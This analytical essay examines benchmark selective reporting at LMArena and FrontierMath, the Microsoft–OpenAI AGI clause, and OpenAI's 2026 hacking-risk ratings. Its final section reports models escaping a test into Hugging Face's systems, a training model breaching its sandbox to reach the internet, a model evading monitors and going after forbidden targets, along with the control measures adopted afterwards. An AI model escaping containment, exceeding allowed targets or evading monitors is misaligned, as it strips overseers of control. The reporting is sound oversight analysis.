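Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested a larger effect, but their paper is inconsistent about its size. The summary of results gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The first figure would require the variants' scores to have a typical spread of about 65 points, and the second about 27. LMArena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the discrepancy supports that complaint. LMArena estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which looks reasonable because the calculation above gives 14 for the same case.

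LMArena also argued that the excess disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant wins its place with 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, averaging them all cuts a 16-point excess to 8. LMArena said it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 models at once. But developers advertise their scores on launch day, when the excess is greatest. LMArena could remove the excess immediately by discarding the votes that the developer used to choose the winner.

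The two identical Cohere models scored 17 points apart, which is about what chance would produce. LMArena took their overlapping margins of error as evidence that nothing was wrong, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from a chance difference.

### When the variants really differ

Real variants differ, so a developer who tests 27 of them may find one that is better than the rest. LMArena considers this a benefit of the leaderboard, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model.

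The calculation can allow for real differences. Let σ be the standard error and τ the typical spread in the variants' true quality. The measured scores then have a spread of √(τ² + σ²), and the best of 27 will lie about twice that far above the group's average. The part of this lead that is real is, on average,

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With σ at 8 points, the lead divides as follows:

| Spread in true quality | Average lead of the best variant | Real | Luck |
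|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 points | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| 20 points | 43 | 37 | 6 |

If the variants differ a lot, most of the winner's lead is real. So LMArena is right that private testing can identify better models, and some of the gain from 27 trials is real. But users benefit only if the developer releases the winning variant, and Meta did not. "Better" here also means more appealing to Arena's voters, who may like emoticons and long answers more than paying customers do. Luck of this size would move a model only a few places, so tuning for voters probably explains most of the difference between second place and 32nd.

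Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing all the scores would let readers correct for selective reporting. In its reply, LMArena promised clearer labels and rules but neither of these measures.

### FrontierMath and the company that paid for it

Keeping a benchmark's questions private should prevent a model from learning the answers in training. Epoch AI built such a benchmark, FrontierMath, from very difficult mathematics problems and announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI introduced its o3 model and said it had solved more than 25% of the problems.

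Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and it did not explain what OpenAI had received in return until January 2025, when it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was the sponsor, but many of them did not know this.

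OpenAI could have used the FrontierMath problems to improve o3, but there is no direct evidence that it did. In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Outsiders could not check that promise. A company can also benefit without training on the problems, for example by learning which kinds of mathematics its model needs to practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems held back from the company.

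In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and it scored about 10%. *Nobody's perfect* lists Epoch's possible explanations for the lower score. OpenAI might have used better supporting software or more computing power. It might also have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that an OpenAI employee told users the company had tuned the released model for speed and cost.

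OpenAI's research chief had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more computation per problem. The company's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The gap is therefore poor evidence that o3 had learned the answers, but it does show that the 25% came from a system OpenAI's customers could not buy.

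Extra tries can also raise a score, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo on hacking tasks. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. A developer can truthfully report whichever figure supports the verdict it wants.

### Testing on the problems OpenAI could not see

Epoch's remedy was a hold-out set of problems whose solutions it keeps from OpenAI. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would still own the 50 questions and be able to read them. A company with the questions could hire mathematicians to find the answers.

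Epoch later gave stronger protection to Tier 4, its hardest group of problems. OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in that group and their solutions, but Epoch withholds the other 20 entirely. In the easier Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems but lacks the solutions to 53.

If OpenAI's models had memorized solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company holds. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* give results for two models that OpenAI has since replaced:

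| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on problems that OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what memorization would produce, although those problems may be easier. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch found the difference was not statistically significant. With only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 percentage points either way. The hold-out sets make large-scale memorization unlikely, but they are too small to rule out an advantage of 5 or 10 points.

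### Both benchmarks in 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath. An AI-assisted review the following May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark. In June Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. All the FrontierMath scores above are from the old version, so they are not a guide to current models. Wrong answers in the key probably made the models look weaker than they were, since a correct solution would have counted as a failure.

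OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Google, which has no such access, had its system tested more strictly for *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch staff entered the Tier 4 problems themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems. Google had set no limit on the system's computation, so the result is not directly comparable with those of models whose computation was capped.

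Epoch has also changed its terms for newer work. It sells access to the programs that check answers to its *Open Problems* collection, and on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page it commits to offering that access uniformly, with no exclusive customer. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, went further by choosing 68 problems that no one had solved as of August 2026, so there were no answers for a developer to own. They gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem and counted all the failures, so a developer could not advertise a few successes and hide the rest. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four models solved none.

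Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, but it sells detailed evaluations to the AI developers it ranks, as well as to other businesses. Gujarat's auditors had a similar conflict of interest. Arena has less room than an auditor to invent a result because the public votes, but it still decides how often each model appears and how many variants a developer may test in private.

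In 2026 Arena added a ranking for alignment, or how closely models' behavior matches what people intend. It covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements to the wrong source or falsely reports that it has finished a task. OpenAI's models took several top places in the preliminary results, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. If customers choose models by this ranking, developers will have a commercial reason to inflate their safety scores too.

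## The Microsoft–OpenAI clause on artificial general intelligence

From 2019 to 2026, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its main backer, had a clause under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term usually means AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare that it had built AGI and Microsoft a reason to delay that verdict. By contrast, a company that overstates its model's score on a leaderboard rarely faces an opponent who would lose money if people believed the claim.

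### Rights to "pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" in return. OpenAI later stated more directly on its website that Microsoft's licenses and other commercial terms applied only to technology from before AGI. Elon Musk's lawyers quoted that passage when he sued the company, and HackerNoon reproduced it.

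OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its 2018 Charter committed it to making AGI benefit all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 contract used nearly the same words, as The Verge reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* after the contract became an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. But the 2019 announcement described a more demanding system, one that could master a field to the level of a world expert and do so in more fields than any one person. A system that did most office work competently would come much closer to meeting the contract's definition than the announcement's.

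The contract's wording also leaves several questions open. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks which people the system has to outperform, how to value their work, and whether anyone can measure this before companies use the system. Suppose a system outperforms people in 60% of jobs, but those jobs account for only 45% of all wages. It has crossed the threshold if "most" refers to jobs, but not if it refers to wages.

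Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI stood to gain from that verdict, but it would have found the power hard to use. It depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and GeekWire reported that a Microsoft executive acknowledged at the trial that his company had at one point held effective approval rights over major transactions. A surprise declaration would very likely have ended in court.

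### A test of about $100 billion

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. According to a summary of that report reproduced in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so the systems would still have had to outperform people.

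The figure came from a limit on what investors could earn from OpenAI's for-profit arm. In a January 2023 memo to the company's board, Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, according to trial testimony that GeekWire covered. The profit test thus tied AGI to the point where OpenAI could pay its early investors everything it owed them.

Profits are much easier to check than an ability, because accountants can count them and a court can enforce a clause that depends on them. The profit test also reduced the conflict between the companies, because Microsoft would have less to lose from a declaration once it had collected its full return.

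But profit is a surrogate for ability, as amyloid plaque was for patients' health, and the two can diverge. A very capable model might earn little because rivals sold something similar or because OpenAI judged it too dangerous to release, while a less capable one might earn $100 billion by attracting a huge audience for advertisements. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so it could have built AGI by any ordinary definition years before it met the financial test. Microsoft would meanwhile have kept its rights to the technology that the original clause was meant to withhold.

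The profit threshold still left some room for judgment. The reported wording required the "ability to generate" the profits, so OpenAI could have argued from a forecast before earning them. The threshold may also have risen over time. A footnote to the 2023 memo gave a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. If the test followed the investors' limit, four such increases would have raised the threshold from $92 billion to about $191 billion.

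### The expert panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, and it needed Microsoft's consent. It could have lost as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't complete the change by the end of the year, according to The Verge's *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. This gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position when the two companies renegotiated the clause.

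On October 28 OpenAI (2025) announced the result in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an "independent expert panel" would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would also keep its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even if the panel found that some of them were AGI. This removed the clause's most drastic effect, but several other terms still depended on AGI. The table compares them with the terms the companies announced in April 2026.

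| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| License to models and products | Through 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue paid to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
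| Microsoft's cloud as the only one offering developers direct access to OpenAI's models | Until AGI | Ended |

Revenue was probably the biggest thing at stake. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and those payments would essentially stop if the panel verified AGI. But Microsoft's interests were no longer purely opposed to OpenAI's, because as a shareholder it would have recovered part of its loss from the money OpenAI kept. Until AGI was declared, the agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built its own AGI with OpenAI's technology, which gave Microsoft a small reason to want a declaration.

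The panel could reject a declaration of artificial general intelligence but could not make one, so it guarded against a false "crossed" verdict but not a false "not crossed" verdict. This made sense while OpenAI was the party with a reason to declare too early.

An expert panel can also replace a vague ability with a definite event, the panel's verdict. Reuters compares the clause with catastrophe bonds, whose investors cover the cost of a disaster in exchange for regular payments. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Later bonds relied more on triggers anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of experimental drugs similarly promise extra payments if the FDA approves the drug by a certain date. The FDA's approval of aducanumab was a clear event, even though scientists disputed whether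 the agency should have granted it. Microsoft and OpenAI could likewise have disagreed about whether a model was AGI and still known whether the panel had verified it.

The panel's members would still have needed some basis for a decision. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The announcement also left out how the companies would choose and pay the members, and what access the members would have to OpenAI's models.

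In Gujarat, the factories chose and paid their auditors, and the auditors reported what the factories wanted. A panel that Microsoft and OpenAI chose together might have done better, since each company could have blocked members who favored the other, but one that OpenAI chose alone would have added little to OpenAI's own declaration. Outsiders could not tell which kind of panel the contract called for.

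The lack of criteria mattered at least as much, because the two chief executives disagreed widely about what would count as AGI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claims of AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real test would be the world economy growing by 10% a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. Depending on which view it adopted, a panel might have rejected every declaration for years or approved the first it received.

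### Removing the consequence

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, "remains the same" (OpenAI, 2026), but they still did not publish the definition or the process.

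Two months later they dropped the clause. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took this phrase to mean that the clause had ended. Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion and noted that the panel had been removed too. OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

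The Information reported that the new cap on payments was $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after about $190 billion in sales. The companies had again agreed on a sum of money, this time with a date attached, but they no longer used it to measure intelligence.

If nothing depends on a verdict, nobody has to make one, and neither party gains by distorting it. Microsoft and OpenAI could remove the verdict's consequences because the payments and licenses were theirs, and they could set an end date for each without reference to AGI. The public took no part in the negotiations, although the original exclusion was supposed to serve humanity's interest in who controlled AGI. This approach is harder to apply to a rule that requires safeguards for a dangerous model, since removing the consequence would also remove the protection.

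Some reasons to claim AGI remained after the change. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had placed at its highest danger level for hacking. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

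A reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That seems a fair description of how OpenAI used it at the launch, though Brockman may also have meant what he said. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) objected that Astra trailed several of Anthropic's Claude models on the academic test Humanity's Last Exam. That result is weak evidence either way, because a system could outperform most workers and still trail a rival on an exam.

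The removal of the clause does not fully explain why OpenAI's leaders felt free to claim AGI, because Altman made his podcast remark while payments still depended on a verified declaration. An informal claim carried little risk for OpenAI under either contract. But under the old contract, Microsoft had a financial reason to challenge a formal claim. It now has little reason to object, and as a shareholder it may even benefit if customers believe the claim.

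Another contract, Amazon's with OpenAI, may still contain such a trigger. The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. If so, OpenAI would again stand to gain money from a verdict of "crossed".

### Unmeasurable, or just inconvenient?

The clause may have ended because nobody can measure AGI. The companies tried a general description, then a sum of money, then a panel with no published criteria, and none of these settled what counts as AGI. Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. According to The Decoder, later that year he and OpenAI's chief scientist set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

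The other explanation is that the companies dropped the clause for ordinary business reasons. OpenAI wanted to sell through other cloud companies and was reportedly preparing to list its shares, and investors would want to know how long it would owe Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. The April agreement was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). It ended both the AGI clause and Microsoft's remaining exclusivity, and Amazon quickly began to offer OpenAI's models. Microsoft got payments that a declaration of AGI could no longer stop. Both companies said the new terms gave them "greater predictability".

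A simplified example suggests that the difficulty of measuring AGI would not have been enough by itself. Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft $6 billion at the end of each of the next five years, but stops paying as soon as the panel verifies AGI. If the chance of this is p in each year, the expected total in billions of dollars is

6 × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p)⁵].

If Microsoft thinks AGI is far off and puts p at 10%, it expects to receive about $22 billion. If OpenAI thinks AGI is close and puts p at 40%, it expects to pay about $8 billion. Microsoft would want a fixed payment of at least $22 billion to give up the clause, and OpenAI would offer at most $8 billion. With these beliefs, the companies would keep the clause unless one of them received something else in exchange or badly wanted certainty. OpenAI received the freedom to sell on any cloud, and a company about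 to list its shares has good reason to want certainty.

Vagueness still affects the price. OpenAI might have been confident in its models but doubtful that a panel without clear criteria would ever approve a declaration. If that doubt lowered its estimate of p to 20%, it would expect to pay about $16 billion, and the two sides would be much closer to a deal.

Commercial reasons therefore explain the timing better, and probably most of the content, though the lack of a usable definition made the clause easier to trade away. After the Amazon deal, Altman also told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer making deals that would stop when it arrived. OpenAI never formally declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel of outside experts had nothing to verify, and nobody found out whether it could have reached a verdict both companies would accept.

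## OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for hacking ability

In 2026, OpenAI had to judge how dangerous its models' hacking ability was under rules it had written itself. In February it treated a model as "High" for the first time, and in September it rated another, Astra, "Critical", the top level. Between those decisions, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and critics argued that the models had already crossed the Critical threshold.

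These events give some evidence about two opposite suspicions. OpenAI may have put off a Critical verdict because one would be expensive. Or it may have welcomed one, because a model that is dangerously good at finding security flaws is also a valuable security product.

### The two thresholds

The thresholds come from the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. In the table below, an exploit is a working method of attacking a system through a software flaw. Misalignment means a model acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it.

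| Level | A model reaches it if | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | It removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Tighten security, add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
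| Critical | Without human help, it can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them; or, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

The framework does not quantify "many" or define "novel" or "hardened", its word for well-defended. Taken alone, the halt clause would let OpenAI resume work as soon as it had written down a suitable standard, although other passages require safeguards that actually reduce the risk during development. The appendices describe standards only for High. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but in August 2026, when Astra was close to the threshold, it was still promising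 a revision.

The people who apply these words all answer to OpenAI. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and report suspected violations, but OpenAI decides whether a model warrants outside testing.

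In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company said it had separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Neither account describes a role for anyone outside OpenAI in reaching the verdict.

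### February: a High rating without proof

In December 2025 OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the High level, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. Two months later it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests in which the model attempted professional-level hacking puzzles, attacked real flaws in web applications, and carried out multi-step operations in a simulated network. Earlier models had failed at least one of these tests, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. OpenAI considered passing them all necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated network had no defenders who might notice and respond to an attack. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule this out, so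 it applied the High safeguards.

OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, did not work consistently enough to be rated High. On the web-application test, which OpenAI used to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and the new one 90%. Each score came from 102 attempts (34 tasks with three tries each), so the models differed by about three successes, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. If this test decided the rating, OpenAI could hardly have ruled out High for the older model either.

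### The missing safeguards

Days after the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. It said OpenAI had rated the model High without adding the safeguards against misalignment that its framework calls for. The accusation mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.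 The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

The framework lists safeguards against misalignment as a requirement for large-scale internal use of a High model. It mentions autonomy only when describing the risk, not as a condition of the requirement. This supports the critics, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. But the framework also allows OpenAI to meet the misalignment standard by showing that a model cannot act autonomously. On that reading, OpenAI could have complied without new safeguards if it had good evidence that the model lacked this ability.

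OpenAI did not have evidence that strong. It treated the hacking threshold as crossed because it could not rule the ability out, but treated autonomy as absent because its tests had not shown it. These are opposite burdens of proof for the same model in the same release, and the more lenient one meant OpenAI did not have to add another set of safeguards. OpenAI may have sincerely believed the model was not autonomous, but its choice of burden mattered at least as much as the test results. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

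### July: a breach during a test

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a hacking test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later published their own reviews of the incident.

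Several outside experts thought the models had reached Critical. In a July article on the breach, Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that a plain reading of the framework suggested the models had. They had worked on their own over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

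Johnston also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The framework refers to exploits "of all severity levels", and the flaws used in the Hugging Face breach may not have included the most serious ones, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. But a model can also reach Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal, regardless of how severe the flaws are. To rule out this route, OpenAI would have had to argue that the attack was not novel or that the targets were not well defended. When Nolan asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson did not answer directly and said a review was under way.

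The breach also weakened OpenAI's February argument, because models that had attacked another company for days without direction plainly had long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards against misalignment were now.

On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they said that OpenAI did not learn that its models were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop all internal tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them safely.

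The attorneys general had good reason to worry about the tests, because evaluators remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, which makes the evaluation itself more dangerous. But a ban on testing would also remove the main evidence for a Critical verdict, so under a rule of "not crossed unless shown", OpenAI would never have to give one.

### August: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI kept testing, and on August 7 it announced that, based on recent evaluations and expert opinion, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Astra had played no part in the July breach. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It gave no reasons for those ratings and did not mention the unreleased model that had taken part in the breach.

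On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company was also monitoring far more of its research, which added computing work equal to about 20% of the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

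OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and the evidence about Astra, so nobody can tell how much the threshold contributed. The company had stopped some work immediately after the breach, before it said anything about Astra and Critical. It might have paused much of its training even without the framework.

The phrase "cannot rule out" also allowed OpenAI to continue. Under the framework, a model the company expects to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development, but only a model that has reached Critical triggers the halt clause. Some Astra training met the new security rules and continued. OpenAI's position was stricter than an ordinary High rating but less strict than the full halt critics had demanded in July.

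### September: the verdict and the release

On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI had more evidence than the perfect but doubtful score on a public test of writing exploits. The replacement test used 20 flaws, all in a browser component. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system. It combined them into attacks that broke out of the browser's protections and gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system.

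This is strong evidence of dangerous ability. Outsiders can partly check it, because OpenAI said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers, who can see whether they are real. It is less clear whether the evidence meets the wording of the threshold, because a browser and an operating system may be critical but are not obviously "many" systems. OpenAI read that word generously, which was probably right for a safety rule.

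The severity of the flaws is a reasonable ground for treating Astra differently from the July models. Full control of an operating system is close to the kind of attack that Johnston said OpenAI might require. But the July models attacked real companies, while Astra worked under test conditions. OpenAI could have read the breach just as generously.

Two days after the verdict, OpenAI released Astra to the public, with the limits on advanced hacking work that Fortune (2026) had reported. A wider group of defenders was to get access later through the Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI also monitored every session in which outside users let Astra operate tools, and could stop the model if it seemed to exceed its instructions. According to Axios, these checks could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

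Besides judging Astra's ability, OpenAI had to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it could release the model. The company's leaders could therefore accept that a model was dangerous and still decide to release it. OpenAI is supposed to set a target for each safeguard, but the framework contains no figures, and the Safety Advisory Group assesses the overall result.

Some of OpenAI's results supported release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modeled on the July breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI also believed that the safeguards on its public products in July would have prevented the breach.

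These figures still leave a good deal of risk for other safeguards to handle. If each trick has an 8.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten has a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting at least one past the model's own refusals. Separate filters and account checks are meant to catch those cases. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The model sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to. A few days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings.

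### New rules after the verdict

OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, linked the change to Astra approaching the Critical threshold. On September 28, after Astra's release, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

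By then another model, still in training, had reached the internet. On September 20 it got limited access through a flaw in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before the company stopped the work. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause a job if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. After the incident, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

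OpenAI set out its new approach on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes three stages: research in isolation, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

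Two of the newer rules should make a verdict harder to distort. Every frontier model needs a review at each stage, so less depends on whether OpenAI calls it High or Critical. Since August, OpenAI has also required monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is easier to make than deciding whether an attack is "novel".

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new emergency system that can halt a research model within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. That removes one source of delay, but people still have to make the decision. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the choices at each stage, and the same board committee as before supervises it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that in November OpenAI began a pilot in which METR and three other organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

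OpenAI's clearest stops in 2026 followed events. An escape leaves much less room for a convenient interpretation than the question of whether a model is Critical, which the company could argue about for weeks. But an escape is a poor trigger for a safety rule, because by then the danger has already arrived.

### Did OpenAI delay a costly verdict?

OpenAI's treatment of the July models best supports this suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, so a Critical rating would have cast doubt on a product that customers were using and triggered the halt clause. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to list its shares. It declined to say whether the models were Critical, then confirmed Sol's High rating without explanation. This doesn't prove that the rating was wrong, but a company with so much to lose from a higher rating owes outsiders its reasons for choosing a lower one.

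The case is weaker for Astra. OpenAI disclosed its concern the day after it reached its conclusion, on preliminary evidence, and tightened its controls at once. In the 25 days before the final verdict, OpenAI seems to have delayed using the word "Critical" more than it delayed protection.

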